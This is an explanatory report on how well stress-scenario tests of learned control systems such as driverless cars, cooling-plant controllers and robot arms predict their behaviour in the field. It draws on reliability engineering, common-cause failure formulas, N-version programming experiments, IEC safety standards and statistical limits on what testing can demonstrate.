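# How well stress-scenario testing of learned control systems predicts their behaviour in the field

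## What a stress-scenario test is and what it would mean for it to predict

A learned control system controls physical equipment using, at least in part, a model trained on data. Examples include driverless cars, robot arms and the controllers of some large cooling plants. Engineers write older controllers rule by rule, but much of a learned controller's behaviour comes from its training data, so nobody can tell from the code how it will act in conditions that the data hardly covered. Developers therefore test these systems before release, partly on stress scenarios, which are test cases modelled on rare conditions with serious consequences, such as a power outage or two sensors that contradict each other. The field means real service after release, as opposed to simulation, laboratory or test track. Whether stress scenarios predict behaviour in the field is mostly an empirical question,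 but "predict" has several meanings, and a test can be predictive in one sense and not in another.

### The parts of a learned control system

All three machines repeat the same loop. Sensors measure the surroundings and the machine itself, a controller turns the measurements into a command, and actuators (motors, valves, brakes, pumps) carry it out. Each machine also has a fallback outside the loop that takes over when the controller fails or its output breaks a limit.

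*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides a driverless car's software into four modules. The sensing module collects data from cameras, radar and LiDAR (ranging by laser), and the perception module uses neural networks to identify lanes, traffic lights and objects in these data. The planning module estimates where other road users will go and picks a path, and the control module issues the steering and braking commands. Some designs combine the last three modules into a single network. On the industry's scale of automation, a Level 3 car needs a person ready to take over, while a Level 4 car, such as a local driverless taxi, performs its own fallback, which is generally to stop when the system is uncertain (Fortune, 2025). Some operators add remote assistance, in which staff respond to queries from a vehicle that is uncertain how to proceed.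 According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a Waymo taxi treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally requests confirmation first.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a cooling-plant controller that reads 50 measurements every five minutes, including temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. Ten neural networks then predict, for each of up to 100,000 candidate actions, the energy use and 24 quantities that must stay within limits. Each action consists of 12 settings, such as water temperature and the number of pumps. The controller discards any action predicted to violate a limit, leaving a wider margin where the networks disagree, and usually sends the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. The plant's old rule-based controller takes over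 if a violation exceeds the tolerance, if no permissible action is left, or if an operator switches the learned controller off.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a similar loop in Google's data centres, where the local control system checks every command a second time before the equipment acts on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), citing the lack of a public primary source. The distinction doesn't matter here because a trained model is in the loop either way.

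*YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of robot arms with a fisheye camera on each wrist. A policy (the trained model that maps observations to actions) receives the two images and the robot's joint measurements, and returns 32 small movements. The robot executes 8 or 16 of them before the policy receives new observations. A conventional low-level controller drives the motors. The usual fallback for a robot arm is a protective stop.

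### From hazard to recorded result

*A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) lists four things testers need: a subject, an environment, a task, and an "oracle" that separates correct behaviour from incorrect. In one stress scenario, an outage darkens the traffic signals at a junction. The hazard is that cars from four directions may enter the same space with no signal to order them. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, and later authors call a scenario described in words like these a functional scenario.

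Nobody can run a description, so the tester next picks parameters and gives each a range (a logical scenario), then one value for each (a concrete scenario). *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique* (2020) gives a small example, in which a car at 50 to 100 km/h and a pedestrian at 1 to 2 metres per second become a car at 60 km/h and a pedestrian at 1.1. For the dark junction the ranges might be an approach speed of 20 to 50 km/h, up to three waiting cars, and a delay of 2 to 120 seconds before remote assistance answers. One concrete scenario is then 40 km/h, two cars and 10 seconds. (These values are invented.)

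Adding a pass criterion turns the concrete scenario into a test case. The obvious criterion, "no collision", is a poor one because a car that stops and never moves again meets it. The same problem appeared in *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested robot-arm policies on household tasks. Policies without task-specific training were rated 78 to 83% safe but completed almost no tasks. Between half and four-fifths of that apparent safety came from runs in which the arm never engaged an object. The criterion for the junction should therefore require the car to stop at the line, give way in turn, and clear the junction within, say, a minute of its turn.

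The tester then runs the case in a simulator, on a track, or in a mix of the two, and records the result. A pass or fail alone gives little information. Peng and colleagues log which safety rule was broken and at which step, and they let the simulated run continue after a violation so that the safety verdict and the task result stay separate. Comparing the test with field behaviour later also requires a record of the parameter values and the software version.

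One of those parameters, the 10-second wait for remote assistance, may be unrealistic. The tester sets it in a test with a single car, but in a real outage it depends on how many other cars are requesting help at the same time. Waymo attributed part of its trouble in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 to a backlog of such requests, though the same protocol had worked in smaller outages.

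Testing conflicting sensor inputs follows the same steps, but the pass criterion is the hard part. At one of the plants that Luo and colleagues describe, the thermometer inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the master thermometer on the supply pipe, and the limit on the supply temperature was 45°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the master thermometer to exactly 45°F. If the chiller's thermometer had drifted, the higher setting saves energy and keeps the water within the limit. If the master thermometer had drifted instead, the water is 2°F too warm, but the readings used for the pass criterion still look fine. A stress test of this condition therefore needs a third, trusted measurement or a simulator in which the tester sets the true temperature.

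The simulation gap is the difference between what a system does in a simulated scenario and what it does in the same scenario with real hardware. Birchler and colleagues call it the reality gap and attribute it to the simplifications that keep a simulation practical to run. In the simulator that Nishizawa and colleagues built, for example, an object attaches to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it. This rule avoids an artefact of the physics software, in which held objects slowly slide, but it also prevents grasps from failing through slipping, so running more simulations will not reveal those failures.

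### Faults and how often they come

A random hardware fault comes from wear or chance, and it can affect one copy of a device and not another. A systematic fault comes from design, software or training. Every copy has it, and it appears whenever its triggering condition occurs. Luo and colleagues don't use these terms, but the problems they list include likely examples of both. A sensor stuck at one reading is probably a random fault. Sensors that reported in different units from the constants in the safety limits were a systematic fault, and so were conflicting limits that left no permissible action.

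The distinction matters because a single test reveals different things about the two. If a tester triggers the clash of limits once, the result holds for every plant with the same configuration. Breaking one thermometer on purpose shows what the controller does with a broken thermometer, but not how often thermometers break. Fault injection means deliberately feeding a system faulty signals, delays or losses to see how it responds. Testers who do this have to assume a fault distribution, meaning how often faults occur, what form they take, how long they last and which ones occur together. They might assume a constant 2°F offset or a slow drift, but they can easily leave out two sensors drifting together.

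An outage is harder still because it produces common-cause failure, in which several components or machines fail together from one shared cause. Every signal in the district goes dark at once, and every car there meets the same condition in the same hour.

A system's operational profile is how often it meets each kind of condition in service. A taxi fleet in a city with a fragile power grid has a different profile from the same fleet elsewhere, and the same software may fail at a different rate in each place. Luo and colleagues in effect used a profile when they compared their controller with the old one. They sorted the hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and weighted each group by the time the plant had spent in it. The savings came to about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. But the controller saved less in hot weather and under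 heavy load, so a hotter season would probably have given lower figures.

Stress testers deliberately depart from the operational profile, because a test programme that followed it would hardly ever reach an outage. They can correct for this with importance sampling, which means testing rare conditions more often than they occur and then weighting the results to match the conditions' real frequency. But that frequency is poorly known for the conditions of most interest. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) also warn, in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, that sampling by frequency can leave out unlikely combinations of parameters that happen to be critical.

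### Four meanings of "predict"

Someone who claims that a stress test predicts field behaviour may mean any of these:

- a failure seen in the test also occurs in the field;
- a pass in the test means a pass in the field;
- the failure rate measured in the test matches the rate in the field;
- the test ranks competing controllers in the right order.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a controller is tested in 1,000 scenarios, and each scenario later occurs once in the field with the controller unchanged.

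| Invented numbers | Unsafe in the field | Safe in the field | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 16 | 34 | 50 |
| Passed by the test | 4 | 946 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 50 scenarios the test flags, 16 (32%) turn out unsafe in the field, which is weak if "predict" means that test failures recur. The passes look much better, since only 4 of 950 (0.42%) are wrong, compared with the 2% of all scenarios that turn out unsafe. The test also catches 16 of the 20 unsafe scenarios (80%). But its failure rate is 5% against a field rate of 2%, so it overstates the danger by a factor of 2.5. Overall agreement is a useless summary here because test and field agree in 962 of 1,000 cases, while a test that passed every scenario would agree in 980.

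For a second invented controller, the test flags 30 of 1,000 scenarios, 6 of which are unsafe in the field, and passes the other 970, 24 of which are unsafe. The failure rate is 3% both in the test and in the field, even though the test missed 24 of the 30 unsafe scenarios. The test also ranks this controller as safer than the first (3% against 5%), although it is less safe in the field (3% against 2%).

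The percentages also depend on the operational profile. If unsafe scenarios were ten times rarer, at 20 in 10,000, and the first controller's test remained as good at catching unsafe scenarios and clearing safe ones, it would catch 16 of the 20 and raise about 346 false alarms. The share of its flags that are correct would fall from 32% to about 4%.

Robot-arm experiments can measure the same separation, because researchers can run one policy both in simulation and on hardware. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below real ones, yet simulation ranked three policies correctly on both tasks. Nishizawa and colleagues identified the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, but do not claim that the success rates match. With 20 real runs per policy, some of the orderings measured on hardware are themselves uncertain. *A Practical Recipe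 Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses separate statistics for the order of the policies, the trend in their scores, and the loss from ranking a clearly worse policy first.

Most of this work ranks policies by success, and rankings by safety may not carry over to the field as well. When Peng and colleagues ranked three policies by how often they finished a task safely, the simulated and physical rankings agreed in all four settings. But the correlation between simulated and physical rates of safety violations was 0.09, and only two of the six orderings from simulation held on the physical arm. The same kinds of unsafe act occurred in both, such as knocking an object over before opening a drawer. Part of the mismatch may come from the scoring, because a human operator judged the physical runs and an automatic monitor judged the simulated ones. Even so,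 simulation predicted safety violations at least loosely in the first sense of "predict", but not in the third.

For outages and conflicting sensors in service, hardly anyone can fill in such a table. The events are rare, and a city-wide outage that affects a thousand cars counts as one event. A cooling plant yields about 300 data points a day, but all from a single site, and each of the trials that Luo and colleagues ran lasted only three months. When conditions in those trials got bad enough, the rule-based controller took over, so the records of the worst hours show how the fallback behaved, not what the learned controller would have done. Sensor conflicts often go unnoticed; the team found some only by watching the controller closely or after it had lost control of the plant. Operators also hold most of the records, and a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues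 that Waymo should be much more forthcoming about its incidents. Finally, developers fix what a test flags, ideally before release, so the top row of the table stays nearly empty however long the system runs.

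## What reliability engineering and process control assume about faults

Engineers of chemical plants, aircraft and power stations had too few failures to measure failure rates directly, so they listed what could go wrong, estimated how often each part fails, and combined the estimates into a figure for the whole system. People who test learned control systems have adopted these older methods, which work well for thermometers and valves but rather badly for trained models.

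### Lists of hazards, and what never gets onto them

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the drawing of a plant one pipe or vessel at a time. For each one, they combine a quantity such as flow or temperature with a guide word such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse", and ask what could cause that deviation, what would follow from it and what would stop it. For the chilled water in a cooling plant, the cause of "more temperature" could be a stopped pump, or a thermometer that reads low, so that the controller lets the water warm up. A cause with a serious consequence is already a functional scenario, and a tester turns it into a concrete scenario by choosing values, for example that the thermometer reads 2°F low for six hours on a hot afternoon.

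In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists every component, every way it can fail (a valve can stick open, stick closed, leak or move slowly) and how each failure affects the system. This gives the tester a long list of single faults to try. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, such as "water too warm and no alarm", and works down through AND and OR gates to the component failures that could produce it. Its most useful product for a tester is the set of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the event. In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a system that needs two of its three devices to work. Its minimal cut sets are the three possible pairs of devices, so the tester knows which three double faults to inject.

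All of this depends on someone identifying the hazard. Lundteigen and Rausand note that the analyst has to add a separate block to the diagram for any single event that can disable the whole safety system, such as the loss of a power supply. If nobody thinks of the shared supply, the diagram shows the branches as independent and the calculation gives an acceptable result.

FMEA also tends to miss accidents in which no part has failed. At the plants that Luo and colleagues describe, the sensors that reported in different units from the safety limits were all working. For the San Francisco blackout, a HAZOP team would have come up with "no signal" at a junction within minutes, but a study of one car has no obvious place to record that the remote-assistance staff are busy with other cars. The gaps are wider for a trained model. It is easy to list "perception network misses a pedestrian" in an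 FMEA, but the column for causes stays mostly blank because nobody knows in advance which mix of clothing, light and background will cause the error.

### From a failure rate to a probability of failure on demand

Once the analysts have a list of component failures, they need frequencies. The usual model gives each device a constant failure rate λ, in failures per hour, and the probability that it still works after t hours is

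R(t) = exp(−λt).

A constant failure rate means that a ten-year-old valve is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* defends this assumption for the middle of a product's life. Failure rates plotted against age tend to look like a bathtub, high at first while manufacturing defects show up, flat for most of the useful life, then rising as parts wear out. The constant-rate formula is inaccurate outside the flat stretch. For fuel pumps that wear with use, NIST calculates that about 30% fail within 4,000 hours, while the constant-rate formula with the same 8,000-hour scale would give 39%.

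Safety devices add the complication that their failures are often hidden. A shutdown valve may stand open for months, and if it has stuck, nobody finds out until a technician tests it or an emergency calls on it. Engineers therefore calculate an average probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is also the fraction of the time that the device is dead without anyone knowing. If technicians test it every T hours and restore it to new condition, the average over one interval is

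PFD = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − exp(−λt)) dt ≈ λT/2,

because for small λt the bracket is close to λt. Two channels of which either suffices are useless only when both have failed, so the integrand becomes (λt)² and the average becomes (λT)²/3.

If λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and the channels are tested yearly (T = 8,760 hours), then λT = 8.76 × 10⁻³. One channel has a PFD of about 4.4 × 10⁻³, and two have a PFD of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 170 times lower. Squaring the one-channel figure would give 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is too low because both channels are most likely to be in a failed state late in the interval, when they have gone longest without a test.

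Lundteigen and Rausand list what the formulas rest on. The channels are identical and independent, technicians test them at the same time, hidden failures dominate, and the rate is constant. Independence carries most of the weight. To relax it, engineers use the beta factor, β, the fraction of failures that come from a shared cause and take out every channel at once. The two-channel formula becomes

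PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

With β = 10%, independent double failures contribute about 0.2 × 10⁻⁴ and shared causes contribute 4.4 × 10⁻⁴. The total, 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, is about 18 times as high as the value calculated by assuming that all failures are independent.

| Channels, any one of which suffices | PFD | Hidden dead time per year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 38 hours |
| Two, independent | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 13 minutes |
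| Two, β = 10% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 hours |
| Three, independent | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 seconds |
| Three, β = 10% | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 hours |

The third channel adds almost no reliability. Once a tenth of failures share a cause, the plant owner does better to look for that cause than to buy another valve. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) uses a slightly simpler expression that gives practically the same figure for two channels.

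The PFD therefore depends heavily on β, which the petroleum industry long took from expert judgement and from figures for nuclear plants. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and sorted the failures into independent and shared. They suggest β values of 11 to 20%, compared with 5 to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. For process transmitters, which measure level, pressure, temperature and flow, 32 of 112 hidden dangerous failures belonged to a shared event, and the suggested β rose from 6% to 15%. In the worked example, that change alone multiplies the PFD by 2.4. For some types of equipment, one installation had no shared failures and another had far too many, so an average β may not describe either one.

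Using the average PFD over the test interval also assumes that the emergency occurs independently of the state of the safety device. This assumption matters more for stress scenarios than for ordinary plant upsets. It fails when a power cut both causes the emergency and cuts the device's power supply. The PFD on the day of the outage may then be close to 1, even if the yearly average is low.

### Stress that speeds up wear

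Tests under ordinary conditions rarely produce enough failures to estimate the rate λ. The amount of information a test provides depends on the number of failures, not the number of devices tested. According to NIST, 5 failures among 10 units provide more information than 2 among 1,000. Manufacturers therefore run parts hotter, damper or at a higher voltage than in service to make them fail sooner. They then multiply the time to failure under stress by an acceleration factor, AF, to get the time to failure in service.

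For failures that heat speeds up, the usual model is the Arrhenius equation from chemistry,

AF = exp[(E/k)(1/θ_use − 1/θ_test)],

where θ is temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant and E, the activation energy, depends on the chemical process that is destroying the part. Suppose a part works at 55°C and the manufacturer tests it at 125°C. For a process with E = 0.7 electronvolts the factor is about 78, so 1,000 hours in the oven stand for nearly nine years of service. For a process with E = 0.3 it is about 6.5, and the same 1,000 hours stand for about nine months. (The energies are invented, but not outlandish.) A part that is open to both processes can come through the oven unharmed and still die in its second year, from the one that the heat hardly sped up.

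For this reason, NIST insists on a separate factor for each failure mechanism. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (2007) gives as a basic guideline that the test must produce the same failure mode seen in the field, and also advises keeping extrapolation short. A guide from the standards body ASTM calls the assumption of a common mechanism crucial to the final estimate. Too much stress can also cause failures that would never occur in service, such as a melted housing.

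Some manufacturers test prototypes far beyond their rated conditions to see what breaks. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* distinguishes using these tests to find and redesign weak points, which is widely regarded as useful, from using them to demonstrate reliability. Claiming a demonstrated reliability from a handful of units at one extreme stress is justified only if a single failure mechanism dominates and its relation to the stress is known.

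Stress scenarios for a learned controller resemble tests that look for weak points. They can expose a real weakness, but they have no acceleration factor to convert time under test into time in the field. Thicker fog gives a neural network a different input rather than wearing it out faster, and the errors it causes may be unrelated to those the network makes in light mist. A tester can still estimate how many years of driving 1,000 simulated dark junctions represent, but that estimate is based on how often junctions go dark, not on the physics of the failure. If the frequency is a guess, the number of years is also a guess.

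### Handbook predictions set against measured failures

For decades, many American engineers took the failure rate λ for electronic parts from a military handbook, MIL-HDBK-217. For a transistor, the handbook gives a base rate, which the engineer multiplies by factors for temperature, power rating, voltage, quality and environment. The engineer then adds up the rates for all the parts. *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217* (Peter, Das and Pecht, 2015) collects comparisons of such predictions with measured results. It is an appendix to the US National Academies' report on reliability growth, but the views in it are the authors' own.

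The comparisons use the mean time between failures, which is 1/λ when the rate is constant. Across 14 commercial and avionics products, the measured time was between 0.54 and 12.2 times the predicted one, and 12 of the 14 lasted longer than predicted. For American defence systems, the predicted times were instead too long, by factors of 1.2 to 218, so no single correction would fix both sets of predictions.

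A 1987 trial of nine vendors' military radios gives only weak evidence that the handbook can rank competing designs. Predictions ranged from 811 to 3,080 hours and results from 51 to 6,903. Two radios had the same prediction of 2,000 hours, but their results were 624 and 51. The rank correlation between prediction and result is about 0.54, which could easily be luck with only nine radios.

The critique by Peter and colleagues warrants some caution. They favour a rival approach, which models the physical process behind each failure, and they drew many of their cases from publications about mismatches, so the spread they report is not that of a random sample. They write that office workstations and PC servers outlasted predictions by three orders of magnitude, but their own table gives ratios of 11.8 and 7.5. They reject constant failure rates altogether, whereas NIST considers them a fair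 description of most of a product's life. Even so, a tenfold error in either direction is serious.

Their explanation for the misses is directly relevant to learned systems. In two surveys of failed electronic systems that they cite, faulty parts caused only 22% and 16% of failures. Design, manufacturing, software and management caused much of the rest, and adding up the failure rates of parts leaves these causes out. Extrapolation also produced errors. When engineers applied the handbook's model for memory chips to a newer 64K chip, it predicted a failure every 13 seconds.

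### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Redundancy works for hardware because one valve can wear out while another keeps working. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming to get the same benefit for software. Separate teams each write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, the calculated gain in reliability is as large as it was for two valves. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this conclusion is "not immediate for software", because it depends on how far design faults cause independent failures.

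In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same carefully debugged specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests, with a different set for each program so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a trusted reference program. They counted any discrepancy as a failure, even in an intermediate result.

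The individual programs were very good. Over a million cases, six of the 27 never failed, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed 9,656 times. But they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Given their individual failure rates, independent programs would be expected to produce about 127 cases in which two or more failed, and fewer than one in which three or more did. The actual counts were 1,255 and 704. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

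About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs, and most of these shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases at the limited precision the specification required. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also qualifies. The programmers hadn't copied each other, and Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification. Some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, so people working separately can make the same mistakes on them.

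The experiment has limits, most of which Knight and Leveson state. It covers one problem, the programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their degrees. Proponents of N-version programming attacked the paper, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only one hypothesis, the statistical independence of failures. They had claimed that the gain from using several versions may be smaller than the theory predicts, not that there is no gain. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the reliabilities that life-critical software needs.

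The million cases are also stress scenarios of a kind, since each represents an unusual event on the radar. Knight and Leveson estimate that, at one such event every ten minutes, a million cases would correspond to about twenty years of operation. They do not measure that rate, and at one event an hour the same results would represent more than a century.

Interest in N-version programming has returned. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. Learned controllers already contain something similar, such as the ten neural networks in Luo and colleagues' cooling controller, but all ten learned from the same plant's records. If the master thermometer was wrong when those records were made, all ten networks learned the same error, and their agreement is very weak evidence that they are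 right.

### What carries over to a trained model

Sensors, pumps, brakes and network links wear out and break in much the same way whether or not they are connected to a neural network. For these parts, λ, β and the test interval keep their meaning, subject to the errors already described.

The trained model has no comparable λ. Its weights don't wear, so whether it fails in a given hour depends on whether a triggering condition turns up in that hour. Any failure rate therefore belongs to the model and its operational profile together. Installing a second copy doesn't help: two copies with the same input produce the same output, β is 1, and the two-channel formula collapses to λT/2. (Two copies behind two different cameras receive slightly different pictures, so one may get right what the other gets wrong. That puts β somewhat below 1, but nobody can say how far without measuring it.)

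Repeated testing also loses its value for a trained model. In the formula, testing twice as often halves a single channel's PFD, because each test catches hidden failures and a technician repairs them. But a trained model that passed a set of scenarios last year will generally pass them again this year if nobody has changed it, and any fault those scenarios don't trigger will remain. Process engineers know a milder version of this problem. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010) has a separate measure for "test independent failures", which a functional test doesn't reveal no matter how often technicians run it.

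When hardware fails and a learned controller has to respond, reliability data and stress-test results can be combined to estimate how often the controller will mishandle the fault. In an invented example, a plant has 20 important thermometers, each of which drifts once in ten years, and the controller mishandles 30% of the drifts that testers inject. The expected number of mishandled drifts is then 20 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6 a year. The 30% comes from the stress test, and the rate of two drifts a year comes from the reliability data. If the handbook rate is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate will be too, even if the stress test was perfect. And if one technician calibrates all 20 thermometers against the same faulty reference, they will go wrong together, which single-fault tests don't cover.

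### How the safety standards treat design faults

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industries, treat systematic faults separately from random hardware faults. For random hardware faults they require a calculation. They grade safety functions into four safety integrity levels, and for functions that act only rarely, each level has a PFD band: 10⁻³ to 10⁻² for level 2, 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ for level 3, and 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ for level 4. By PFD alone, the two-channel system of the worked example falls in the band for level 4 if its channels are independent and in the band for level 3 if β is 10%. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) reproduces formulas from IEC 61508-6 that account for this dependence between channels, with one β for hidden failures and another for failures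 that diagnostics detect.

The PFD does not include systematic faults, such as programming mistakes. For these, the standards set requirements on how people develop and maintain the system. They require a written specification of the safety function, reviews, tests traced back to the specification, control over every later change, and an assessment by people with some independence from the developers. These requirements are stricter at higher levels.

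This is a sound reply to the objection that rates don't fit design faults, since nobody assigns them one. But it leaves the question of prediction open, because a level 3 certificate records a hardware calculation and the steps people took, and nobody has measured how often the software will be wrong. The requirements also depend heavily on the specification. A reviewer can check a line of code against the sentence it is meant to implement, but no such sentence exists for any particular weight in a neural network, and nobody has managed to write a complete specification for much of what a perception network does, such as recognising a pedestrian.

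The standards bodies are now working on that gap. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) gives information and guidance on three arrangements: a learned component inside the safety function, a conventional safety function around equipment that a learned system controls, and learned tools that help engineers design safety functions. A series of technical specifications, TS 22440, is meant to go further, with parts on requirements, guidance and examples of application. ISO/IEC registered the first part in May 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of the third closed in April 2026. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the second part keeps the same three arrangements and covers risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures. A related BSI scope text adds details specific to machine learning and general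 considerations on how security threats can affect safety. Going by these descriptions, the series extends IEC 61508's approach of improving processes and architectures, and doesn't try to assign a failure rate to a trained model.

Process engineers already understand how to put a conventional safety function around a controller, and they can do the same with a learned one. Under IEC 61511, the analyst may not assume that a control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour (0.088 times a year, or about once in eleven years) unless its makers built it to the standard, however well it has done in tests. With the two-channel system from the worked example behind such a controller, the calculated frequency of an accident is 0.088 × 4.6 × 10⁻⁴, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The learned controller can then be fairly poor without making the plant dangerous, though the assumed failure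 rate is a convention and a bad enough controller will exceed it.

The multiplication holds only while the safety function is independent of the controller, a condition that Lundteigen and Rausand also attach to the PFD. If both rely on the same thermometer, a drift in its readings can cause the controller to act wrongly and also prevent the safety function from triggering, so a stress scenario should obviously test that fault. The arrangement also needs a simple device that can detect danger without the learned model's help. A float switch can detect that a tank is too full, but no comparably simple device can detect a pedestrian. A driverless car that falls back on stopping also creates a new hazard if it stops in the middle of a dark junction.

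## What statistics lets a test programme conclude

Multiplying the number of times thermometers drift per year by the fraction of drifts the controller mishandles gave the expected number of failures per year from drift. The same calculation works for any other condition, and adding the results gives the failure rate in the field.

### The failure rate as a sum

Suppose testers sort everything a driverless car meets in service into scenario types. Type i occurs fᵢ times per million miles, and the car fails in a fraction pᵢ of those occurrences. With k types on the list, the field failure rate is

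λ = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + fₖpₖ + f_new × p_new,

where the last term covers types that nobody has listed. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use this sum without the last term. They divide all the conditions the car is designed for into types, so nothing is left over by definition. A real catalogue of scenarios has no such guarantee.

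| Scenario type (invented numbers) | Occurrences per million miles | Failures per occurrence | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary junction | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.10 |
| Dark junction | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Conflicting sensors | 2 | 1 in 20 | 0.10 |
| Unlisted types | 30 | 1 in 50 | 0.60 |
| Total | | | 0.82 |

A stress test measures only the failures per occurrence of the scenario types on the list. How often each type occurs must come from field logs, outage statistics and reliability data. If the same car moves to a city where signals go dark ten times as often, the total rises from 0.82 to 1.00, even though every stress-test result is still correct.

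The fraction pᵢ also depends on the operational profile, because it is an average over all the dark junctions the car would meet, from empty ones at 3 a.m. to crowded ones in the evening rush. A tester who runs mostly crowded junctions will probably overestimate the fraction for the field, unless they use importance sampling to correct for this.

### Three over n

Take a single type. If the system fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

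(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes 1,000 trials at dark junctions without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure probability in such trials is below 0.3%. One failure in n trials raises the upper limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs 58% more trials to make the same claim.

The 95% confidence level means that a system worse than the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of finishing the tests without a failure. It is not the probability that this system is better than the limit, because that probability also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

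The formula applies only if the trials are independent and representative of the conditions in the claim. A thousand cars in the same blackout are not a thousand independent trials. Simulated runs at approach speeds 1 km/h apart also provide less information than the same number of independent runs. A developer who fixes every failure and then counts only the clean reruns can't use the formula at all.

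### A billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil airliners as probably the most frequently quoted requirement of its kind. The limit, which excludes software faults, is less strict than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets the limit takes 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one machine or 34 years for 10,000 machines.

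Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), set a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli then checked whether developers could establish the required reliability sooner by extrapolating from the results of earlier repairs. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.00077 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities and extended it to the required level, about eleven orders of magnitude below the last data point. On that line, the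 program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Butler and Finelli concede that testing is more feasible for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues describe makes one decision every five minutes. Suppose a simulator needs a tenth of a second per decision, and the target is 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the lowest rate an analyst may assume for an ordinary control system under IEC 61511. That target equals 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per decision, so the tester needs 3.6 million decisions without a failure, which take 100 hours of computing. A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take more than a century. The simulator's speed is invented,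 and a real test would need more decisions because successive decisions at one plant are far from independent.

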